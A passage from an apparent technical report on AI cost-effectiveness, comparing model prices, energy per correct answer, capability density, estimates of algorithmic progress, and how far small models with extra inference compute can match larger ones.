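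The average cost per success can also be much lower than the cost of each additional success. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, ran DeepSeek V3.2 on 400 puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. With a simpler harness, it solved 57.5% of them at $0.25 per puzzle, and with a more elaborate one, it solved 67.25% at $0.62. The average cost per solved puzzle rose from $0.43 to $0.92, but each additional solved puzzle cost about $3.80. The same calculation is useful for deciding whether to pay for a larger model.

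### Scores and costs in current model families

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines several evaluations into an Intelligence Index and reports the average cost per task. In July 2026 it tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells in three tiers: Sol, Terra and Luna. The scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), and the dollar cost for Sol comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. The costs for Terra and Luna are calculated from their reported discounts of about 50% and 80%. The costs for the two Claude models are the ones Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June.

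| Model, at its highest setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | about $0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | about $0.21 |

Luna reaches 86% of Sol's score for a fifth of the cost. Sol scores eight points higher than Luna and costs 83 cents more per task, or about 10 cents a point. Fable 5 scores one point higher than Sol and costs another $2.21 per task. However, an index point does not equal one solved task, and the eight points between Luna and Sol could include the only tasks a particular buyer cares about.

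Each GPT-5.6 model has several settings for how much it reasons. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) reports that for every setting of Terra, the middle tier, some setting of Sol or Luna was either more intelligent at no extra cost or equally intelligent for less. A large model that reasons briefly can therefore be better value than a medium one that reasons at length.

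OpenAI released a larger step up, GPT-6 Astra, in September. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), it scored six points more than Sol, but its tokens cost 2.5 times as much, at $10 per million for input and $50 per million for output. It tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis changed its index after the scores in the table were published, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Sol a score of 47 on the newer version, which puts Astra at 53.

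The ranking of small and large models can reverse from one test to another. OpenAI says that Terra and Luna both outperform Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, at around one-sixteenth of the cost. On the Intelligence Index, Luna is nine points behind Fable 5. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, and its cost figures are estimates, but both results could be correct for the tasks each test covers.

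Higher token use can also offset part of the savings from a lower price per token. Astra cost about 60% as much per task as Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, mainly because it used fewer tokens than any other agent there. Among the older models that Erol and colleagues tested, o1-mini's output tokens cost less than half as much as GPT-4o's, but an attempt at an AIME problem cost several times as much because o1-mini wrote so much reasoning. The extra tokens were worthwhile in that case, since o1-mini solved 53% of the problems and GPT-4o only 15%. The newer o3-mini had the same token prices as o1-mini and solved 77%, at less than a third of o1-mini's cost per attempt.

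### Accuracy per watt and per joule

Energy use follows compute more closely than prices do, and researchers can measure it directly for models whose weights are public. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters on about a million questions. Half were real requests to ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning problems with known answers. The models ran on eight kinds of processor, from one in an Apple computer to data-centre hardware. A chat answer counted as correct if another language model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model.

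Their headline measure divides accuracy by the average power drawn in watts, so it ignores how long a model takes. Larger models score higher on it, and on Nvidia's B200, Qwen3-32B's accuracy per watt was about 21% higher than Qwen3-8B's. The published figures imply that the processor drew about 253 watts whichever model it ran, so the measure ranks models on the same processor by accuracy alone. Accuracy per joule also takes time into account, because energy is power multiplied by time. Its inverse is the energy used per correct answer, which is the formula of Erol and colleagues with joules in place of dollars. Qwen3-8B used about 11,500 joules per correct answer and Qwen3-32B about 16,900, so the smaller model was more efficient, although it answered 57.5% of the questions correctly and the larger one 69.5%.

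These measurements come from a processor that handled one request at a time. Data centres handle many at once, and with 64 simultaneous requests the order changed:

| Model | Accuracy per joule, 1 request (× 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy per joule, 64 requests (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.9 | 104.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.2 | 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (mixture of experts) | 6.7 | 132.2 |

In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' figures, GPT-OSS-120B moves from last place to first when the batch size changes, although they say that relative rankings stay stable. A small dense model may therefore be the most efficient choice on a laptop with one user, while a mixture-of-experts model with many more parameters is more efficient in a busy data centre. A given model also runs less efficiently on the laptop. Even without batching, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule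 as Apple's M4 Max.

Numerical precision also matters. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cut Qwen3-14B's energy use on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, by a factor of 3.2, but lowered its accuracy from 54.5% to 49%. That was slightly above the 48.5% Qwen3-4B scored at full precision.

The study's best-known result is that local models can answer 88.7% of the questions, which is the share that at least one of the models got right. This figure has the same weakness as coverage, because somebody has to know which model to ask for each question. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.4% correctly.

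Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million questions, divided between four small models and Qwen3-235B. When software chose the right model 80% of the time, energy use fell by 64% and cost by 59%, compared with sending every question to the large model. The simulation sends every wrongly assigned question to the large model, so mistakes waste money but never produce a worse answer. In practice, some hard questions would go to a small model.

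The best range of model sizes again depended on the task. When Qwen3-235B could pass questions to models of up to 4 billion parameters, the cost fell by 65% for chat and 53% for reasoning problems. Raising the limit to 14 billion increased the savings to 89% and 69%. Raising it to 120 billion added only two more percentage points for chat but 18 for reasoning.

The comparisons above use single questions. In a small test with GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require tools, Qwen3-30B used only about 15% less energy per task than Qwen3-235B, even though it has about a seventh of the active parameters. The smaller model drew half the power but ran 65% longer. Both solved fewer than one task in ten, so the test is weak evidence of which is more capable.

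### The case for small models in agents

Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that small models should do most of the work in agents. They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. They claim that small models are capable enough for most of what agents do, easier to adapt to that work, and cheaper.

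Belcak and colleagues argue mainly that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a general model can do. Its instructions confine the model to a few repeated operations, such as calling a tool in a fixed format or extracting data from a document. A developer can record these calls, group similar ones and fine-tune a small model on each group. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. Large models would still handle open conversation and general reasoning, and a large model could direct small ones. As evidence of capability, they cite xLAM-2-8B, which beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, reaches much the same position and reserves large models for cases such as complex multi-step reasoning or safety-critical judgement.

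Belcak and colleagues say that serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. This is roughly the ratio of their sizes, as expected for dense models. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters needs less than five times as much arithmetic as the 7-billion-parameter model. Market prices for open-weight models also differ by less than their total sizes do. In the August 2025 prices that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used, a million output tokens cost 13.8 cents from Qwen3-8B and 88 cents from Qwen3-235B. The models solved 58% and 70% of the reasoning problems, respectively, so if their answers were equally long, the small model would cost about a fifth as much per correct answer. This advantage depends on someone noticing which of the small model's answers are wrong, and 42% of them were.

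The most common objection to using smaller models is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, so it will do better even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling laws assume a fixed architecture and ignore fine-tuning, and that a small model can reason for longer with the same compute. Some of their evidence doesn't answer the objection, because it compares new small models with older large ones. For instance, they note that the SmolLM2 models match 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, but newer large models are now available too.

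A second objection is that a specialised model may sit idle much of the time, while a provider can keep one general model busy with requests from many customers. The specialised model's owner also has to pay people to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that these drawbacks may outweigh the lower cost per token and call the question open. The batching results above partly support the objection, since a model that serves one request at a time achieves less than a tenth of the accuracy per joule it could reach with batching.

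OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* makes a different case for large models. It says that a frontier model may be the best value even for a routine request if getting the answer right in one pass saves retries and review. OpenAI sells such models, but the arithmetic can support its claim. In the example at the start of this section, the small model was cheaper unless checking an attempt cost more than 42.5 cents. An automatic check, such as whether a tool call has the right format, costs far less than that, but having a person read every result can cost more.

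Belcak and colleagues also expect agents to break complex problems into subtasks so simple that a large model's broader understanding would add little. Small models could then do more of the work with the least compute. But a lead model usually has to split up the problem, and the tokens it uses to plan, write briefs and read results add to the compute needed for every subtask.

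## How quickly does the compute needed for a fixed capability fall?

A cheap worker model may be able to do a task next year that needs a frontier model this year. How soon this happens depends on how fast developers reduce the model size, training compute or price needed for a given level of performance. The main estimates of the yearly reduction in training compute range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, largely because researchers hold different things fixed. Estimates for prices vary even more.

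### Capability density

One way to measure progress is to ask how large a model built to a standard recipe would have to be to match a given model. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, call that size the model's effective parameters and define

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues worked out the effective size in three steps:

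1. They trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. From these they fitted a formula for the loss as a function of size and data, counting only the loss on the answers to benchmark questions.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score. Most of the small reference models scored no better than guessing, so they used larger, well-trained models for this step.
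3. For any other model, they converted its score into a loss and the loss into a size, on the assumption that the reference model had 1 trillion training tokens.

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open base models and five benchmarks of exam questions, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while later models such as Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. A straight line fitted to the natural logarithm of the highest density rises by 0.0073 per day. The highest density therefore doubles every 95 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.0073), or grows by a factor of about 14 a year. They call this exponential growth the densing law.

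The law is fitted only to the densest models at each date, so it does not describe typical models. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the most capable open models but not one of the densest. The fit is also sensitive to contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions end up in the training data, because a model trained on those questions gets a high density and can set the density record. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not solve it.

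The effective sizes are also extrapolations. A 9-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 has an effective size of 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest model used to fit the loss formula. The estimated rate depends on the period too. On MMLU alone, the slope was 0.0048 per day before the release of ChatGPT, which is a factor of 6 a year instead of 14.

Whether the trend appears at all can depend on the benchmark. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested the densing law on factual questions, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Doubling a model's size added about 4.5 percentage points to its accuracy. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a given size should have gained about 15 points a year, but they gained less than 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small worker may therefore soon reason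 as well as today's much larger models, but it will probably know fewer facts.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Density concerns the number of parameters, while most other estimates concern training compute. Researchers usually call a fall in the compute needed for a given performance "algorithmic progress", even if part of it comes from better data. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well models predict two standard collections of text. They estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

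To cover practical tasks as well, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models within three Llama families, since Meta had used one recipe for each family. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute.

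That figure depends heavily on k. If k is small, extra compute adds little capability, so a given improvement in algorithms replaces a lot of compute. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. For each of a series of scores, it picks out the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through their compute over time. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of almost 60 in an average that gives more weight to the scores with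 better data.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of text | Pre-training compute | about 3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Training compute, without distilled models | about 6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five benchmarks, base models only | Parameters | 12 to 14 |
| MIRI | Intelligence Index | Training compute of the most efficient model so far | 16 to 60 |

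Part of the difference comes from post-training, which an estimate based on text prediction leaves out. MIRI also measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to reach a level that somebody else reached first. The later developer knows that the goal is attainable and can train on the first model's outputs. The first model may also have used far more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first to reach a score of 45 in MIRI's data, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of progress in algorithms. On MIRI's fitted line, the compute needed for a score of 45 falls by a factor of 30,000 a year, while for a score of 50 it falls by a factor of 2.

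Rohin Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, argued in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* that the result depended largely on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When MIRI left both out, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still considered the estimate too high, because developers increasingly train for benchmarks and because newer models do more of their reasoning at run time. MIRI scored each model at its highest reasoning setting and did not count the inference compute this takes. Their predictions ended up fairly close. MIRI predicted that the minimum training compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold by September 2026, and Shah predicted a 13-fold fall. MIRI's overall estimate is also a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

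A single yearly factor may not apply to models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains grow with compute. At the performance of a transformer trained with only 10¹⁵ operations, all the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8 compared with LSTMs, an older type of network. At 2023 compute levels, the reduction was much larger, and 72% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the rest came from adopting the balance between model size and data that Hoffmann's team recommended. Progress of this kind comes in jumps, so the average of past years is a weak guide to the next one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

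### How small models catch up

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The refitted Chinchilla formula from the section on scaling laws predicts the same loss for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens as for a 9.5-billion one trained on 1 trillion. With 15 trillion tokens, the 8-billion model matches a 23-billion one trained on 1 trillion. The increase in quantity alone would therefore raise density roughly from 1.2 to 2.9, a factor of 2.4, and the formula probably overstates the benefit of such long training. The measured density rose more than 30-fold, from below 0.1 to about 3, so most of the rise must have another cause, such as better data or closer preparation for the benchmarks. Epoch AI also suspects that better data account for most of what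 researchers have called algorithmic progress.

Training a small model for longer raises its density but also uses more training compute, so a model can improve on the first measure while getting worse on the second.

A third method is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In the usual form for pre-training, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone, which shows only the token that came next. Developers can also train the student on text that the teacher writes.

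The teacher adds to the bill in two ways. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge and colleagues, counts the full compute roughly as

6 × N(student) × D(student) + 2 × N(teacher) × D(student) + 6 × N(teacher) × D(teacher)

where the second term is the cost of running the teacher on the student's training text and the third is the cost of training the teacher. Take a 2-billion-parameter student and a 27-billion-parameter teacher, each with a trillion training tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²² operations. Running the teacher takes 4.5 times as much and training it 13.5 times as much, so the total is 19 times the cost of the student alone.

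Using this accounting, Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation produces a better student than ordinary training for the same compute if the teacher already exists or will serve many students. The advantage lasts only up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. If a developer needs just one student and has to train the teacher first, ordinary training is generally better. Companies that already sell a large model therefore have an advantage in making small ones. Catch-up estimates also understate the total compute needed, because they count the compute used to train the follower but not the model it learned from.

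Distillation does not by itself give a model a higher density. Of the pruned or distilled models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the model it came from. They suspect developers had not trained the others for long enough. Because they compared each model with its larger original, their results don't show whether the same small model would have done worse without a teacher.

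The compute needed to train a model with a given capability can also fall without the capability becoming cheaper to use. MIRI compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B. It took about a tenth as much compute to train and, in its reasoning mode, scored higher than the older model. But it cost about as much per token and generated far more tokens, so it was more expensive to use.

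### Price per token and price per task

The price per token for a fixed capability has fallen very fast. Xiao and colleagues report that a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in December 2022. By August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash outperformed GPT-3.5 at 7.5 cents per million tokens, about 1/267 of the price. Epoch AI found that prices fell by factors of 9, 40 and 900 per year for three different levels of performance. But these figures don't include how many tokens a model needs for a task, and reasoning models need many more than their predecessors did.

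Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it used to complete an entire benchmark. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Across all models, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two.

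Costs fell much faster at high levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the best-scoring group of models, but only 1.7 for the lowest-scoring group. Since simple work was already cheap, most of the new savings come from work that recently needed an expensive model.

Some of the price fall comes from cheaper hardware and tougher competition. Gundlach and colleagues removed these effects by looking only at open-weight models, whose sellers cannot charge much above cost, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. This matches the 2024 estimate for training compute, but it measures the cost of running models, so the match doesn't confirm either estimate.

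Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. A buyer therefore pays less each year for the same capability but more for the best model available. For a company that delegates work, the price gap between the lead model and its workers can widen even as the workers improve.

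*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much smaller fall, using the list prices and capability of all models on sale, not just the cheapest at each level. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the savings came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, so a buyer had to switch models to benefit. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, and the price at constant capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

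Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task. This is weak evidence that prices stood still, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from mid-2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost per task has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Zhu's data cannot test this estimate, because Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to complete a task, and Zhu's task figures cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier. Estimates based on the cheapest models are probably more relevant to a buyer who can choose any worker, since the market average includes many models that nobody looking for value would pick.

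Zhu also found signs of contamination in six of the ten benchmarks that linked older and newer models on the capability scale. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one statistical method it cut the estimated rate of price decline by at least half. Benchmarks can thus rank models correctly and still give a misleading idea of how far apart they are. This matters for every estimate that relies on benchmarks, because yearly factors depend on those distances.

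### Will small budgets catch up with large ones?

The delay between closed and open-weight models gives some idea of how long capabilities take to spread beyond the companies that first develop them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes this delay as "often less than a year", but it relies on studies from 2024 and 2025, so the figure does not reflect the closed models of 2026. The delay matters less for cheap work. On GPQA Diamond in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that the best choices were mostly open models at low and medium cost, and mostly closed ones at the highest accuracy.

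Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap between rich and poor developers will eventually close. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). The first developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the second's 14-fold. With a Chinchilla-style scaling law, the difference in loss after t years is

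gap = A × C₀^(−α) × (3.9^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

where C₀ is the initial compute, A a constant and α = 0.155. At first the gap grows, because the second developer moves ahead. Later the second developer has almost no reducible loss left to remove, while the first is still improving. With their numbers, the gap peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, falls to 0.09 after ten and to 0.01 after twenty. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan's team found, the peak comes only after about ten years.

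Their own evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models. However, no model can score above 100%, so the gap has to shrink once the best models approach that limit. In their comparison of models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow, but the data were too sparse to be sure.

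Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom wrote the earlier paper, later showed that the conclusion depends on how performance is measured. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, models' scores must converge in the long run. On a measure without a limit, they converge only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task that a model can complete half the time seems to grow much faster than that, so frontier models can keep their lead on this measure.

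Both results can hold for the same two models. Suppose a cheap model makes an error in 1% of steps and an expensive one in 0.1%, and that a single error ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the cheap model succeeds 90.4% of the time and the expensive one 99.0%. The cheap model has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and the expensive one a 693-step task. If both error rates then fall tenfold, the difference in success on the ten-step task shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 0.9, while the difference between the task lengths they have an even chance of completing grows from about 620 steps to 6,200. A company that gives its models short subtasks may soon notice little difference between them, but one that wants a model to complete a long job without help will still notice a difference.

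Convergence also requires that improvements reach everyone. Fogelson and colleagues note that leading companies may keep data and algorithms to themselves, which would slow everyone else but only delay convergence as long as some progress is shared. Factual knowledge is a harder case for small models, because *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found almost no progress at a fixed size. The 2025 paper also questions its own argument, because its scaling law describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, whereas reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach skills that such text does not contain. Even if the gap eventually closes, it can widen for years first, and a buyer choosing models now faces the current gap.

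## Can a small model that runs for longer match a larger one?

A buyer can use more compute each time a small model runs instead of waiting for small models to improve. The simplest way is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. With repeated attempts, the model answers the same question several times, and a check or a vote picks one answer. In guided search, the model proposes several possible next steps, a second program scores them, and the model continues only from the best.

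A model one-fourteenth the size of another can make 14 attempts with the same number of operations as one attempt by the larger model, if all the answers are equally long. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 14 succeeds (the coverage) is 51%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the coverage is 1.4%. Extra attempts can therefore replace a larger model on problems that the small one sometimes solves, but they barely help on problems that it almost never solves.

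### Early exchange rates

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave the first careful measurement of this trade-off, using Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and the size of the search can be varied at each turn. Jones trained the models with searches of 64 positions and then tested them with searches of 1 to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, models trained with ten times more compute could play at the same strength with about 15 times less compute during play, until the search was down to a single position.

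Jones expected a unit of compute to help much less during play than in training, and was surprised that the two exchanged so evenly. Jones's explanation is that a search during play only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve the network's decisions in every position it might meet. Jones also found that a player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, which is close to making repeated attempts and keeping the best.

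Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated the Hex experiment and collected data on other techniques. The table shows their estimates of how far each trade can go, converted into multiples.

| Technique | Domain | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | Language | 16-fold | 5-fold |
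| Tree search | Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Removing unimportant weights (pruning) | Images | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Repeated attempts, ten submissions allowed | Programming | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated attempts, unlimited submissions | Programming | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Sardana and colleagues studied the first technique, which uses more compute in training so that the model needs less to run. Repeated attempts use more compute to run the model so that it needs less training. The programming data come from AlphaCode, which writes many candidate programs for each problem. When it could submit only ten of them, further attempts eventually stopped helping, because the filter that chose the ten did not always pick the best. With unlimited submissions, accuracy kept rising. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in the last row, though, because they extended the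 fitted curve over twice the range of their data. On mathematics problems, the coverage of another model, Minerva, levelled off.

Whether this trade saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, training GPT-3 took as much compute as running it for about 10¹² tokens. Suppose a developer cut that training compute tenfold and, at the rate for ten submissions, each answer then took 28 times as much compute. The extra compute for answers would cancel the saving after about 33 million answers, if the original model would have used 1,000 tokens for each (33 billion tokens in total). That would be heavy use for a research project but light use for a popular product.

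Villalobos and Atkinson expect a combination of techniques to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, unless verifying solutions takes little compute. In Hex, the savings from changing the model's size and the search nearly multiplied, but techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. Epoch AI's later *Train once, deploy many* also notes that the trade works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

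### The effect of question difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how the trade between model size and inference compute depends on a question's difficulty. They gave PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They chose mathematics because they expected extra inference compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the challenge is to draw inferences from it. To measure difficulty, they sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five levels by the model's success rate. They also trained a verifier, a model that estimates after each step of a solution how likely it is to reach the correct answer.

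Their main form of guided search, beam search, works as follows:

1. The model writes N possible first steps.
2. The verifier scores each of them.
3. The harness keeps the best N/M steps, and the model writes M continuations of each, which makes N candidates again.
4. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. The harness then adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

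With a small budget, beam search did much better than N independent attempts scored by the same verifier. As the budget grew towards 256 attempts, the advantage shrank, and beam search often fell behind. Heavy optimisation against a verifier's score also turns up solutions that the verifier overrates. Snell and colleagues saw some that ended in repetitive, empty steps and others that were only one or two steps long. On the two easiest difficulty levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. On the third and fourth levels it consistently beat independent attempts, and on the hardest level no method made much progress.

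Snell and colleagues also trained the model to revise its own answers, because simply asking a model to correct itself is largely ineffective on reasoning problems. The model saw up to four of its earlier answers and then wrote another. It turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a majority vote had to pick the final answer from the whole series. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, while hard ones often needed a mixture of revisions and answers written from scratch.

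By choosing the method according to each question's difficulty, Snell and colleagues could match or beat independent attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256. This figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty. The estimate took 2,048 samples per question, 32 times as many as the 64 used to answer it. They acknowledge this and suggest that the same samples could be used both to estimate difficulty and to answer the question.

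Their best-known result is that a small model with extra inference compute can outperform one about 14 times larger. The larger model gave a single answer to each question, and the comparison included training compute. If both models train on the same number of tokens and the larger one has R times as many parameters, the small model's budget is

attempts per question = R + 3 × (R − 1) × (training tokens ÷ tokens in use)

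where the tokens in use are those that the larger model would generate over its lifetime. The second term is the training compute that the developer saves by not building the larger model. The factor of 3 is there because a training token costs three times as much as an inference token. With R = 14, the formula gives these budgets:

| Tokens in use, relative to training tokens | Attempts per question | Coverage at 5% per attempt | Coverage at 0.1% per attempt |
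|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 404 | almost 100% | 33% |
| Equal | 53 | 93% | 5% |
| Ten times | 18 | 60% | 1.8% |
| Both models already exist | 14 | 51% | 1.4% |

Consistent with these numbers, Snell and colleagues found that extra inference compute was often better than a larger model, even on some hard questions, when the model would see little use compared with its training. With heavier use, extra inference compute was better only on the easier questions. On the hardest questions, more training worked better. A company that delegates work usually chooses between existing models, so the last row of the table applies to it, and that result is less favourable than the headline result.

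### Search and repeated attempts with very small models

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) made the strongest claim for small models. With guided search, a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion one on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the same benchmark, and a 7-billion model beat OpenAI's o1. By the inference rule, the 1-billion model could make about 405 attempts with the compute the 405-billion model uses for one answer, leaving out the verifier's compute. The larger models reasoned step by step but did not search, so the comparison doesn't show how much better they would have done with a verifier. The best method also depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem, so a method that works for one small model may not work for another.

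Search guided by an exact check can be more reliable than search guided by a trained verifier. In Moghe and Chin's grid puzzles, the harness could check each proposed program by running it on the solved examples that come with a puzzle. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 15.5% of the puzzles in one attempt and 30% when it reasoned in writing first. It solved 67.25% with their more elaborate harness, which let it look for a new rule when its first idea failed. In the simpler harness, choosing the program that fitted the most examples achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice could have. More attempts to program the same idea therefore brought little improvement, while new ideas helped. Moghe and Chin did not compare DeepSeek with a larger model at equal compute, so the gain doesn't show how much model size the harness can replace.

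Generating repeated attempts requires no verifier, and researchers can measure the attempts' coverage whenever they know the right answers. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026), which cites Brown and colleagues (2024) on repeated sampling, reports results for Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. The next table uses the paper's figures for the fully trained versions and compares them at roughly similar budgets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

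| Model | Attempts | Relative compute | Coverage on GSM8K | Coverage on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 64 | 64 | 36.2% | 12.2% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 16 | 45 | 18.7% | 14.0% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 8 | 55 | 13.2% | 13.2% |

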